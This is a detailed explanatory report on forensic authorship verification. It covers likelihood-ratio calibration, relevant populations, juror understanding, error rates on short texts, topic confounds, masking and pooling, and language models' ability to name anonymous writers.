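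### From raw scores to likelihood ratios

Even LambdaG's raw total, which has the form of a log-likelihood ratio, can overstate the evidence until an analyst converts it. The usual method of conversion, for LambdaG and other systems, is logistic regression. The software takes the scores of the pairs of known authorship, with each pair labelled "same" or "different", and fits a straight line:

ln LR = α + βx

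In this equation, x is the raw score and ln is the natural logarithm. α shifts all the scores up or down, and β stretches or compresses them. The software chooses the α and β that make the known labels most probable, giving the two kinds of pair equal total weight. The analyst then puts the score from the case into the equation.

Morrison's *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios* gives a simple example. Same-source pairs score 6 on average and different-source pairs score 3, and both sets of scores form bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The line that converts a score x to a likelihood ratio (LR) is then ln LR = −13.5 + 3x. A score of 4.5, halfway between the averages, gives a ratio of 1. A score of 5 gives about 4.5, and a score of 6 gives about 90. Real scores rarely fit this pattern. If the two curves have different shapes or spreads, a straight line may leave the ratios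 poorly calibrated, and Morrison proposes a curved conversion instead.

The different-writer pairs must represent the relevant population, the people who could have written the questioned text if the suspect did not. Suppose Morrison's numbers came from strangers on the internet, but the possible writers of the anonymous letter all work in one office. They share jargon and write the same kinds of email, so texts by two colleagues might score 4 on average instead of 3. With everything else unchanged, the line becomes ln LR = −10 + 2x, and a score of 6 gives a ratio of 7.4 instead of 90. If 200 employees, including the suspect, were equally likely to be the writer before the comparison, the suspect's probability after it falls from 31% to under 4%.

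Ishihara and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. Their system compared Amazon reviews of beauty products with reviews of films, using 140 common words and punctuation marks. In one version, the background data had the same mismatch of subjects, while in another it paired reviews of household goods with reviews of electronics. The system separated writers equally well in both versions, but the unsuitable data made its ratios so misleading that Cllr rose above 1. An expert who reported only how well the system separated writers would have missed this problem.

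### Choosing the relevant population

A likelihood ratio depends on how similar two texts are and on how typical that similarity is. If the letter and the suspect's emails both contain "going forward", the shared phrase is weak evidence in an office where everybody uses it. Morrison and others have argued that a score based on similarity alone can't give a meaningful ratio, even after calibration, because it ignores how common the shared features are. But in a 2023 reply that Morrison cites, Vergeer accepts such scores if they perform better than relying on the prior odds alone.

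The likelihood ratio and the prior odds must also use the same population. Company jargon might make the letter 30,000 times more probable if the suspect wrote it than if a random member of the public did, but only 30 times more probable than if a random colleague did. A prosecutor who combined the ratio of 30,000 with prior odds of 1 to 199 would get a probability of over 99%. The jargon shows that the writer is probably an employee, but the prior odds already assume this. The correct ratio is 30, which gives a probability of 13%.

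Critics can fairly object that choosing the population is a matter of judgement. Barlow and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has defined how closely the data must resemble the case, so opposing experts can dispute the choice. Suitable texts may also be hard to find. Real threats, for instance, are rare and often inaccessible. Even with a suitable collection, the analyst has to decide how to form the different-writer pairs. Pairing other people's writing with the questioned text can give different ratios from pairing it with the suspect's known texts.

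A partial solution for LambdaG is to adjust its scores by a fixed rule instead of training a calibration model for each case. In tests on 15 collections of texts, the better of two such rules beat logistic regression about 45% of the time. This removes one set of disputed data, but LambdaG still needs reference texts by other people, so someone still has to choose the population those texts come from.

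A related objection is that the ratio reflects the expert's choices, which a juror might not share. Steven Lund and Hari Iyer argue that Bayesian decision theory covers a person's own decisions and doesn't justify passing a ratio from an expert to somebody else. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues reject this criticism in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2018). A practical response is to calculate the ratio for several reasonable populations and report all the results. The choice of population hardly matters if the results range from 20 to 40, but the court should know if they range from 2 to 90.

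The Forensic Science Regulator accepts that choosing data takes judgement, but expects experts to disclose their sources. If the likelihood ratio bears on a contested issue, they should also let the other side's expert inspect any unpublished data. A linguist who calls a phrase "unusual" after close reading is also assuming a comparison population, usually without describing it. Likelihood ratios at least make that assumption easier to challenge.

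### Jurors, judges and numbers

Research suggests that jurors often misjudge the strength of evidence, whether it is expressed in numbers or words. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in which lay people, and sometimes professionals, received likelihood ratios. Several of these papers compared people's odds before and after they heard the evidence, and found that they nearly always gave it too little weight. After hearing a ratio of a million, the typical participant often acted as if it were less than ten. In one experiment, 64% of participants who were told that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support to the prosecution treated it as evidence for the defence, compared with 13% of those who received a number.

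Explaining the likelihood ratio barely helped. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed people videos of expert testimony with or without an explanation. Morrison and colleagues give the results for participants who did not start at even odds, because at even odds the prosecutor's fallacy and the correct answer coincide. Only 3% of those who heard the explanation updated their odds correctly, compared with under 1% of those who did not hear it. The answers of 13% of those who heard the explanation fitted the fallacy, compared with 17% of the others.

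Some of the underweighting may have been reasonable, because participants who thought less of the testimony also gave the ratio less weight. Defenders of likelihood ratios can also reply that other formats are no clearer. *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, cites an experiment by Bali and Martire in which people read an entire expert report. Their assessments didn't differ significantly according to whether the report's conclusion was a likelihood ratio, a verbal phrase or a flat identification. This result is a good reason not to go back to "identification", but it doesn't show that jurors can use a likelihood ratio properly.

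Judges have had difficulty with likelihood ratios too. In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales objected to a footwear expert's use of them because the figures for the shoes' prevalence were too uncertain. Morrison and colleagues call the ruling an "infamous" example of misunderstanding what the ratios mean. But the court had a point about the data, since a formula can't make up for not knowing how common a feature is.

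The Forensic Science Regulator now ties the precision of the ratio to the quality of the data. With enough good, relevant data, the expert reports the ratio to one or two significant figures. If the data are limited but open to inspection, the expert gives only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable", along with a verbal equivalent. If the opinion rests on experience alone, the expert gives no number and warns that other experts may disagree. Texts that an analyst gathers for a single authorship case will often fall into the middle category. If the accused is one of 200 employees who were equally likely to have written the text before the comparison, a ratio between 10 and 100 means a 5% to 33% probability that the accused wrote it.

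## How often are the systems wrong on short texts?

On questioned texts of about 250 words, LambdaG, one of the best current systems, gets roughly a quarter of its comparisons wrong. Nini and colleagues tested it on travel reviews averaging 252 tokens, close to the 248-word average of the criminal texts that Germany's federal police examined. LambdaG wrongly matched 23 of every 100 pairs by different writers and missed 25 of every 100 pairs by the same writer, so a match has a likelihood ratio of about 3 (75 ÷ 23). If 200 employees were equally likely to have written a letter, a match would raise the probability that a particular employee wrote it from 0.5% to 1.6%.

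### Why length matters

Suppose one writer uses "that" for 1% of all words and another uses it for 2%. If each word were an independent draw, like a ball from an urn, the counts would behave as follows:

| | 100 words | 5,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Usual count, 1% writer | 0 to 2 | 43 to 57 |
| Usual count, 2% writer | 1 to 3 | 90 to 110 |
| Chance that the 1% writer never uses it | 37% | practically 0 |
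| Chance that the 2% writer never uses it | 13% | practically 0 |
| Chance that the 1% writer uses it at least as often as the 2% writer | 39% | about 0.002% |

In a 100-word text, the count of a common word is very weak evidence of who wrote it. Two occurrences of "that" are only 1.5 times as probable from a writer who uses the word at a rate of 2% as from one who uses it at 1%. With 100 occurrences in 5,000 words, the ratio is about 300 million. No real text would justify such a figure, because the calculation assumes that words occur independently, and they don't. Someone who reports a conversation may write "he said that" five times in a paragraph and then not at all for pages. The longer text is still stronger evidence. The noise in a measured rate shrinks with the square root of the text's length, so halving the noise takes four times as much text.

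Most habits are also much rarer than 1%. Someone who writes "although" once in 2,000 words has a 95% chance of not using it in a given 100-word text. The same problem affects the known texts, because an analyst with 100 words by a suspect can't tell whether the suspect avoids "although" or just had no occasion to use it.

Short texts still carry some information because weak hints can be combined. Twenty independent hints, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would give a combined ratio of about 3,300. In practice, the hints overlap and some point to the wrong person.

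### Error rates in the LambdaG tests

Nini and colleagues ran 10,904 test comparisons on twelve collections of English texts. In each collection, half of the pairs were by the same writer and half were by different writers. The table gives the results for eight of the collections, ordered by the length of the questioned texts. It shows false positives per 100 different-writer pairs and false negatives per 100 same-writer pairs.

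| Texts | Known text (tokens) | Questioned text (tokens) | False positives | False negatives | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 139 | 167 | 25 | 22 | 0.73 |
| TripAdvisor reviews | 698 | 252 | 23 | 25 | 0.75 |
| IMDB film reviews | 690 | 366 | 18 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Perverted Justice chat logs | 592 | 754 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Amazon reviews | 860 | 868 | 8 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Enron emails | 763 | 882 | 6 | 13 | 0.43 |
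| News articles | 680 | 942 | 24 | 35 | 0.81 |
| Scientific papers | 1,479 | 2,492 | 19 | 25 | 0.89 |

Among the four sets of reviews, errors are much rarer in the longest texts. But length is not the only factor. The scientific papers are more than three times as long as the chat logs, yet LambdaG made over four times as many false positives on them. Nini and colleagues say this is because academic prose gives writers less room to vary. This is fairly encouraging for casework, where text messages are more common evidence than scientific papers.

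These counts classify every pair as a match or a non-match. Any likelihood ratio above 1 counts as a match, so some of the false positives have ratios of 1.1, which an expert would call inconclusive. Cllr, which also penalises a system for how strongly it errs (0 is perfect and 1 is uninformative), leads to much the same conclusion here. Some of the counts are also small. The 6% for the Enron emails comes from 3 errors in 48 pairs, which is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 17%.

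Other methods rarely did better than LambdaG on the shortest texts. The neural network LUAR, retrained on the Yelp reviews with their topic words left in, made 29 false positives and 22 false negatives per 100. The impostors method made 25 false positives and 45 false negatives. LUAR clearly beat LambdaG on the news articles, with 17 and 21, although recognising topics as well as style may have helped it.

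### The same kind of text at different lengths

Comparing Yelp reviews with chat logs mixes the effects of length and genre. To separate them, Barlow and colleagues varied text length within three of their fifteen collections, using LambdaG throughout. Texts across all fifteen ranged from about 100 to 9,500 tokens.

The shortest texts were text messages by 46 people. With about 100 tokens of known text, Cllr was above 0.9 when the researchers converted the scores by logistic regression, so the system was barely informative. Every conversion method did better with at least 200 tokens on each side. For tweets, Cllr under the two new corrections was no higher than 0.39, even with 500 tokens of known text, where the results were worst. It fell to about 0.05 for company emails with 9,500 tokens on each side. With logistic regression, it was below 0.005 in some of the email tests with at least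 3,500 tokens of known text.

A Cllr that close to zero, which suggests near-perfect evidence, comes from very few people. The email collection had 40 accounts, and half went into calibration, which left 20 different-writer comparisons for each test. A system could get all 20 right and still have a false positive rate as high as 14%. With only 40 pairs to train on, logistic regression sometimes produced a Cllr above 1, meaning that its ratios were misleading on average. An expert who can find only a few dozen suitable pairs for a case runs the same risk.

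Research on German texts points to a similar threshold. *GerAV* (2026), a benchmark for authorship verification, reports that accuracy rises steeply with message length. The accuracy of its best model, a version of Google's Gemma-3 trained for the task, levelled off at around 500 words, and other models nearly matched it at about 1,000. The researchers recommend minimum text lengths for practical use.

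### Scores that grow too large

LambdaG has the opposite problem with long texts. It adds a contribution from every token as if each were new evidence. If a suspect often starts sentences with "as a NOUN" and a comma, the first such sentence in the questioned text is informative. The tenth is much less informative, because anyone who has used the pattern nine times will probably use it again, but the tenth adds as much to the total as the first. Before calibration, LambdaG's scores had a Cllr above 1 on all twelve of Nini and colleagues' collections, and on the scientific papers it was 18.

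The two fixed rules that Barlow and colleagues propose in place of a calibration model both shrink the total:

Square Root Correction: Λ_G = λ_G ÷ √N

Hapax Correction: Λ_G = λ_G × V₁ ÷ N

λ_G is the raw total, Λ_G is the corrected log-likelihood ratio, and N is the number of tokens in the questioned text. V₁ is the number of tokens that occur exactly once (hapax legomena) in that text after the software masks the topic words.

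Suppose a 900-token text has a raw total of 60. If that were read as a base-10 logarithm, the likelihood ratio would be 1 followed by 60 zeros. The Square Root Correction divides 60 by 30, the square root of 900, giving 2, which is a ratio of 100. If 45 tokens occur only once, the Hapax Correction multiplies 60 by 45/900, giving 3, a ratio of 1,000. In a more repetitive text with only 15 such tokens, it gives 1, a ratio of 10. The Hapax Correction also offers some protection against a forger like Jamie Starbuck, who overused semicolons when imitating his wife, because repeating a feature adds less evidence than it would without the correction.

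The Hapax Correction was better than the Square Root Correction on most collections, but not on the text messages, where its Cllr rose above 1 with about 100 tokens of known text. Barlow and colleagues suggest that nearly every token in a very short text is a hapax, so the correction shrinks the score too little. That can't be the whole explanation, since the correction counts tokens in the questioned text and the failure depended on the known text. Neither formula includes the amount of known text, so each corrects a score based on 100 words by the suspect the same way as one based on 10,000, although the first deserves much less trust. Barlow and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't prove mathematically why the corrections work, and that they tested them only on English.

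### Is there a minimum length?

Earlier advice from Maciej Eder, a specialist in computational stylistics, was to use samples of several thousand words, which would rule out nearly every threat and text message. He was writing about methods that count common words. Later systems need less text because they learn what to look for from other people's writing.

In 2022, two deep-learning systems were tested on Amazon reviews cut off at about 100 words. Both turned each review into an embedding, using a network trained on reviews by more than 50,000 people. One system compared two reviews by measuring the angle between their embeddings, and scored a Cllr of 0.56 (lower is better). The other used a statistical model of how much embeddings vary within and between writers, and scored 0.72. An earlier system that counted words had scored 0.71 on Amazon reviews of about 800 words. The tests were not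 identical, but the deep-learning systems apparently performed about as well on texts one-eighth as long.

The systems were still often wrong. At the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, the better system made 17 false positives and 17 false negatives per 100 comparisons, and the weaker one made 22 of each. It also gave some wrong answers with ratios above ten billion, which is stronger evidence than any 100-word review could provide.

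One recent test on mostly short texts gave a much lower error rate, but the figure is misleading. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 47 neural models and three simpler methods on texts in ten languages. More than half of the texts had no more than 100 tokens, and the best model had an error rate of 7.6% at the same kind of threshold. But the different-writer pairs came from the whole pool, so many of them combined texts as unlike as a Korean post and a German news article. A system can tell those apart without using style at all. The benchmark also has a search task, in which a model must find another text by the same author among nearly 22,000. The best model had one in its top five only 26% of the time.

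A fixed minimum text length would therefore be a poor guide for courts. It would exclude some chat messages on which a system does well and admit scientific papers on which it does badly. An expert can more usefully report the error rate for texts of the same length and kind as those in the case.

### Which tests resemble casework?

Investigators often have more known text than questioned text, because a suspect's phone or email account may hold years of messages while a threat is a few lines long. The TripAdvisor and IMDB tests reflect this imbalance, with about 700 tokens of known text and 250 to 370 of questioned text. Barlow and colleagues varied the two amounts separately, so an analyst can look up the combination closest to a case. The Yelp test, with only 139 tokens of known text, is harder than many real cases.

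Most of these tests also involve one candidate, as questions about a suspect usually do. The search task in *AuthBench* is more like looking for an unknown writer among a website's users. In that task, an error rate of 7.6% among 22,000 texts means about 1,650 false matches for each questioned text.

The least realistic feature of the LambdaG tests is that the same person wrote both texts in half of the pairs. Because of this balance, the share of matches that are correct does not carry over to a real case, though the error rates may. The pairs by different writers are more realistic in some collections than in others. The Enron emails all came from one company, so they resemble a case in which the alternative suspects are colleagues.

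The best-known independent tests of authorship verification were competitions run for years by PAN, a workshop series on stylometry and text forensics. PAN replaced them in 2024 with the detection of AI-written text, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026), so its last results on human writers are from 2023. *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2023* (Stamatatos, Kredens and colleagues, 2023) describes 27 entries by eleven teams. The test had 9,656 pairs of texts by 56 people, and half of the pairs were by the same writer. The emails averaged about 2,300 characters, or roughly 400 words.

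The organisers called the effectiveness of all the methods "quite low". The winner combined a pre-trained language model with contrastive training, but a simple comparison of four-character sequences scored nearly as well as the leaders. Nini and colleagues report that a similar baseline beat every entry the year before. The task was hard partly because the texts were short and partly because each pair mixed two kinds of language, such as an email and an interview. Accuracy was fairly high in earlier PAN tests, which compared fan fiction stories with each other.

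### Pooling short messages

Prosecutors can reply that although a single text message may be too short, a phone often holds hundreds, which an analyst can join into one long text. This works when one person wrote all the messages. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Assessing the interpretability of word-based authorship verification methods for forensic applications*, Van der Bliek (2024) compared groups of tweets by 200 users. With five tweets in each group, the program scored a same-writer pair above a different-writer pair about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 15 to 20 tweets, it did so 75% to 85% of the time. At 20 tweets, the best of three methods wrongly judged 23% of different-writer pairs to be by the same writer and 10% of same-writer pairs to be by different writers.

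Many of the better results above already depend on pooling. The Enron texts are emails joined together, and Barlow and colleagues joined each person's tweets and text messages. But they also split each person's messages at random between the known and questioned sides, so two messages from the same conversation, with the same mood, topic and recipient, could land on opposite sides. In a real case, the questioned messages may all come from one bad weekend and the known ones from the previous year. The published figures for pooled messages therefore probably overstate accuracy somewhat.

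The larger problem is that all these tests assume each pool of texts has a single writer. That is reasonable for a locked phone that one person carries everywhere, or for a run of messages that continue each other and mention the same private facts. It is much less safe for a family tablet or a gang's shared account. The assumption would have been wrong in the Starbuck case, where pooling all the emails from Debbie's account would have mixed her writing with her murderer's.

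Suppose a phone holds 20 messages. Its owner wrote 15, and a visitor wrote the other five, including a threat. Each of the owner's messages doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of the owner, and each of the visitor's halves it. Analysed together, the 20 messages give a ratio of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, in favour of the owner. The visitor's five messages alone give 1/32, which points away from the owner. The combined ratio compares the hypothesis that the owner wrote all 20 messages with the hypothesis that somebody else wrote all 20. Both are false here, so the ratio is not reliable evidence of who wrote the threat.

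It is hard to detect a change of writer inside the pool, a task for which PAN still runs a competition, because one short message has too few words to compare with the rest. Unlocking records, locations and witnesses are better evidence of who had the phone. The analyst can also calculate the ratio for the disputed messages alone. If it drops to about 1, the pooled result is evidence only that the owner uses the phone.

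## Do the systems recognise the writer or the subject matter?

If a suspect's known texts and the questioned text are all about football, and the comparison texts by other people are not, the suspect's texts and the questioned text will share words such as "referee" and "offside". A system that counts every word may then report a match even if a different football fan wrote the questioned text. Topic can also hide a true match. *Authorship Attribution in a Forensic Setting* (Hajer, 2024), a master's thesis for Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, describes a case where Alice's known texts are about football and Bob's are about painting. If Alice then writes about painting, the system may attribute her text to Bob.

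In criminal cases, the known and disputed texts are often about different topics. Hajer gives the example of a burner phone, a second phone that someone uses only for crime. The known texts come from the suspect's ordinary phone, where the conversations are about other things.

### Tests that reward topic

Suppose a researcher has 100 posts by each of many people and randomly assigns 75 of each person's posts to training and 25 to testing. Someone who writes mostly about football will have football posts in both sets, so the program can identify that person by learning to look for "offside". Its accuracy will be high, but the researcher can't tell how much of that accuracy comes from style. In a cross-topic test, the researcher trains the program on the football posts and tests it on the same person's posts about other subjects.

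In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading an ordinary test can be. They trained a neural network to distinguish two English translations of the Bible, which differ in style but share their content. When each translation supplied different passages, so that the content also revealed the translation, the network was right 94.9% of the time. When both supplied the same passages in the test, its accuracy fell to 55.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second network, which had seen the same passages in both translations during training, scored 86.7% on that test. The differences in style could therefore be learned, but the first network had mostly learned content. This is an extreme case, and the labels were translations, not authors.

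The drop was much smaller in a test on real authors. Yadav and colleagues took posts by 2,669 Reddit users and treated each subreddit, a forum on one subject, as a topic. When posts were split randomly between training and testing, the true author was among the system's top eight candidates 75.1% of the time. This fell to 68.4% when the training and test posts came from different subreddits. Eight random guesses would include the true author about 0.3% of the time, so the system must have used a good deal besides the subject of a particular forum.

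The real drop from a change of topic may be larger than these seven points. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) warns that topics with different labels can still overlap. For example, someone might post in one forum about a football club and in another about the national league. The paper proposes building tests from topics that resemble each other as little as possible. Yadav and colleagues also used an embedding designed to work across genres, so other systems may lose more.

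### Likelihood ratios from the wrong topics

*Validation in Forensic Text Comparison*, by Ishihara and colleagues, also shows how much the topics in a test affect its result. With texts of 700 to 800 words, Cllr was 0.78 on pairs that combined a beauty review with a film review, and 0.53 on pairs that combined household goods with electronics, two subjects that overlap heavily. An expert who quoted 0.53 in a case about a beauty review and a film review would make the system sound much better than it was. Pairs chosen without regard to topic gave 0.64, so a test on a broad mixture of texts isn't a safe substitute for one that matches the topics in the case.

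The table gives more detail on the earlier finding that unsuitable background data can push Cllr above 1. The system always compares beauty reviews with film reviews, and only the background data change. Cllr is the sum of two losses, one from failing to separate writers and one from poor calibration. The figures are averages over six runs.

| Topics in the background data | Loss from poor separation | Loss from poor calibration | Cllr |
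|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty and films, as in the case | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Groceries and mobile phones | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Any topics | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Household goods and electronics | 0.74 | 0.55 | 1.29 |

The worst individual errors were also larger with the wrong data. With the right data, misleading ratios stayed within about 100 in either direction.

Morrison's calibration example can be adapted to show how a shared topic could hurt an innocent suspect. In the example, same-source pairs score 6 on average, different-source pairs score 3, and a score of 5 converts to a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Suppose those averages come from pairs on different topics, but both texts in the case are about football, which adds 1 to every score. The correct averages are then 7 and 4, and a score of 5 should give a ratio of 0.22. The expert would report weak evidence against the suspect when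 the evidence favours them. With a burner phone, the error would probably go the other way, because the calibration pairs may share topics while the texts in the case do not.

Ishihara and colleagues got their results using only common words and punctuation marks, so a system restricted to these can evidently still be affected by topic.

### Masking

A more thorough remedy is to hide the topic words before the analysis. One way is POSNoise, the labelling step in LambdaG. An alternative called TextDistortion replaces the less common words with uniform symbols. An invented sentence shows the difference:

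| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | The referee missed the foul, but we won the game. |
| TextDistortion | The xxxxxxx xxxxxx the xxxx, but we xxx the xxxx. |
| POSNoise | The NOUN VERB the NOUN, but we VERB the NOUN. |

Both versions keep the comma before "but", which may be one of the writer's habits. POSNoise also keeps the sentence's grammar, which Zeng and Nini see as its advantage over TextDistortion.

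Neither method removes the topic completely. The word "we" remains in both versions, and people probably use it more when writing about their own team than when writing about a painting. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) cites research by Mikros and Argiri, who examined several features that were topic-neutral in theory and found that many varied with topic. The paper treats it as an open question whether style and content can be separated at all.

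Masking can also remove evidence of authorship. Hajer points out that a program that masks every word not on a list of common words will also mask misspellings of those words, such as "becuase". Yet consistently misspelling a common word is the kind of habit that might identify someone, and it has nothing to do with topic.

Analysts don't normally mask texts for neural models. These models learned from ordinary sentences, and their embeddings partly represent what words mean, so replacing words with labels removes information the models rely on. Zeng and Nini therefore masked the texts for LambdaG, n-gram tracing and the impostors method, but not for AdHominem, LUAR or STAR. Nini and colleagues did use LUAR on masked texts, but had to retrain it first.

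Developers of neural systems usually try to remove topic during training instead. One approach is to train a network on paraphrases that keep the meaning and vary only the style. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) uses separate parts of a network for style and content, because a single encoder (the part that produces the embedding) typically mixes the two. Such training may well help, but nobody can confirm that the topic is gone by reading an embedding, so an expert would still need a cross-topic test.

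### What robustness costs

Hajer measured how much masking reduced performance on chat messages from real Dutch criminal cases and on transcripts of phone calls. Each collection had eight texts from each of 50 people, averaging 239 words for the chats and 509 for the calls. The main system used sequences of two to five characters and a support vector machine, a standard program for sorting items into classes. The table gives its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of each person's texts that the system finds with the share of its attributions to that person that are correct.

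| Words left unmasked | Chat messages | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 most common | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| 200 most common | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 most common | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 0.85 | 0.96 |

For comparison, the computational part of the institute's existing method, which counts the 100 most common Dutch words, scored 0.43 on the chats and 0.55 on the calls.

To find out how much each system relied on topic, Hajer needed texts by different people about the same subjects, and knew of no forensic collection that had them. The solution was to use conversations, since two people who are talking to each other are usually talking about the same thing. In the standard task, the system trains on seven conversations per person and then attributes both halves of the eighth. In the "confusion" task, the training data include the other person's half of the conversation that the system is being tested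 on. A system that relies on topic should now name the conversation partner more often. Hajer calls the increase the conversation impact:

conversation impact = share of texts given to the partner in the confusion task − share given to the partner in the standard task

If a system wrongly attributes 2% of texts to the partner in the standard task and 7% in the confusion task, its conversation impact is 0.05.

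Leaving more words unmasked raised both the F1 score and the conversation impact, so no setting was best on both. But with only 100 words unmasked, Hajer's new system was considerably more accurate than the existing one and had about the same conversation impact. Hajer recommends choosing the amount of masking case by case, and masking more when the known and questioned texts differ in topic. That makes sense, but the expert should choose before seeing any results for the suspect. Otherwise, they could also use the choice of setting to get the answer they expect.

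It is less certain that conversation impact measures topic. Hajer compared it with a direct measure of topic's influence, using a small collection in which eight people each wrote about the same six topics. Across 25 models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.68. Hajer concludes that a large difference in conversation impact between models is informative, but that a difference of 0.05 or less doesn't show which model is more robust. People might also pick up each other's phrases during a conversation, which would raise conversation impact even if topic had no effect. Yadav and colleagues looked for this imitation in email list replies and found no meaningful shift towards the other person's style, though people may behave differently on the phone.

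### Telling a language model to ignore the topic

Telling a language model to ignore the topic doesn't reliably make it do so. Schmidt, Gorovaia and Yamshchikov (2024), in *Sui Generis*, gave language models 660 pairs of roughly 500-word passages from Latin sermons by 22 early Christian authors and asked whether the same person had written both. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 80% of the time when the prompt told it to consider writing style, and 70% of the time when the prompt also told it to disregard content and theme.

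The extra instruction mainly made GPT-4o report fewer matches. It recognised 43% of the same-author pairs instead of 68%, while its false positives fell from about 8 to 2 per 100 different-author pairs. With or without the instruction, the results for GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 correlated with how similar the passages were in meaning, and Schmidt and colleagues conclude that semantics can easily mislead such models. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, since two passages by one preacher are probably closer in meaning than passages by two preachers. But it is a reason to doubt any statement in a model's output that only style was considered.

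These models date from 2024, but newer ones can also often identify a writer from content. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name a co-author for 53% of a small set of research papers from the title and abstract alone, compared with 76% from the full text.

### Changes of genre, language and time

Someone who moves from email to text messages may drop greetings, shorten sentences and stop using full stops, even if the subject stays the same. Masking doesn't correct for this, and it may worsen the problem by leaving the system with little except grammar and punctuation.

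Yadav and colleagues studied over 2,000 people who had written both Wikipedia articles and comments on talk pages, where editors discuss the articles less formally. The people whose articles were easiest to recognise were the hardest to recognise on talk pages. This may be partly because each person's model was trained on articles and comments in roughly the proportions they had written, so a model trained mostly on articles would fit articles better. Whatever the cause, an expert can't assume that someone with a very recognisable email style will be recognisable in text messages.

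Accuracy also depends on the language. Mikros reports a 2019 study by Juola and colleagues in which the same people wrote about the same topics in English and Greek. Attribution was significantly more accurate in English, and the researchers put this down to Greek's more complex word forms and freer word order. A Greek verb has many more endings than an English one, so a program that counts exact forms has fewer examples of each. An error rate from English texts is therefore weak evidence of the error rate in a Greek case, even if the method and the amount of text are the same.

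If the known texts are in one language and the questioned text is in another, most of the usual features can't be compared. Juola and Mikros found that a few features, such as average word length and richness of vocabulary, correlate across a person's languages. But many people have similar values on such broad measures, so these measures are unlikely to single out one writer.

Attribution becomes less reliable as the gap between texts grows, even when the language and genre stay the same. Yadav and colleagues trained models on each person's first 50 texts and tested them on later ones. The probability that the models assigned to the true author fell sharply within 24 months, especially on Reddit and the email lists. Models trained on texts from a later period recognised other texts from that period well, so people's writing had changed but was about as consistent as before. Some of the change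 may be in their interests rather than their style, because the test didn't hold topic constant. Either way, the advice for casework is to use known texts from close to the date of the questioned text.

### Can the subject matter count as evidence?

Prosecutors can reply that a text's subject matter is also evidence of who wrote it. If an anonymous letter describes an incident that only three people saw, few people could have written it, whatever its style. Investigators can reasonably use such information when deciding whom to interview, and a system that combines topic with style may place the actual writer higher on their list.

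In court, however, jurors may count the same information twice, as in the earlier example of company jargon. Suppose one of 200 employees wrote an anonymous letter about parking charges, and the court accepts that the writer must be one of the four who had campaigned against them. If those four are equally likely to have written the letter before its style is considered, and the style has a likelihood ratio of 3 for a suspect among them, that suspect has a 50% probability of being the writer.

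But a system that compares the suspect with ordinary colleagues may pick up the words about parking as well as the style. The letter's subject cuts the number of alternative writers from 199 to three, a factor of about 66, so the system could report a ratio of about 200 instead of 3. Jurors who had already narrowed the field to the four campaigners would then put the probability that the suspect wrote the letter at over 98%.

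The risk of matching the subject matter instead of the writer is greatest when the police chose the suspect because of the disputed text's content. If an anonymous letter is about parking and the police pick a suspect for having campaigned about parking, that person's known writing will include texts about parking, whether or not they wrote the letter.

The best safeguard is to compare the letter with what the other three campaigners wrote about parking, so that the subject no longer sets the suspect apart. Jurors can then consider the letter's content for themselves, without software. If the other campaigners left no suitable texts, the expert can mask the topic words, but should tell the court that the likelihood ratio may still partly reflect the subject.

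## Can a language model name an author from memory, and can anyone check how?

A language model can often name the writer of an unsigned text from memory if that person has published a great deal, but almost never if they haven't. The model relies on its pre-training, the stage in which it learned from an enormous collection of text.

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave some of her unpublished drafts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written them, as she recounts in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. It named her from 125 words of a political column. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each guessed a different well-known writer, according to an extract in Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI*. To rule out that Claude had found her name in her account, she had a friend repeat the test on another computer, and she also ran it through the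 API, which connects software to the model without the chat app. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) reports that Claude still named her, and that it also did so from a film review, some fiction and a college application essay.

Piper is one very prolific writer, and she chose the texts herself. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. Semafor's Tom Chivers got the same result as Piper with a passage from his 2019 book, but this is a weaker test because the model may have learned the book's text along with his name.

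### The naming experiments

Desai and colleagues tested whether language models can name a text's author, using 18,677 texts. They gave the models one text at a time and nothing to compare it with. To prevent memorized answers, they used only texts that had never been public or had appeared online after 22 September 2026.

Most of the texts were 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The conference never published these reviews or revealed who wrote them. Hal Daumé, a co-author of the study, had been a programme co-chair of the conference and ran this part alone, so his colleagues never saw the reviews. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right reviewer 55% of the time. Picking names at random from a complete list of the reviewers would give the right answer about 0.03% of the time. Fable 5.2 also gave the right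 username for 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments.

| Model | ICML reviews: right name | Reddit comments: right username | Right when stated confidence was 25% or more | Wrong with stated confidence of 80% or more (share of all answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5% | 31.1% | 86.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% | 16.8% | 76.2% | 0.4% |
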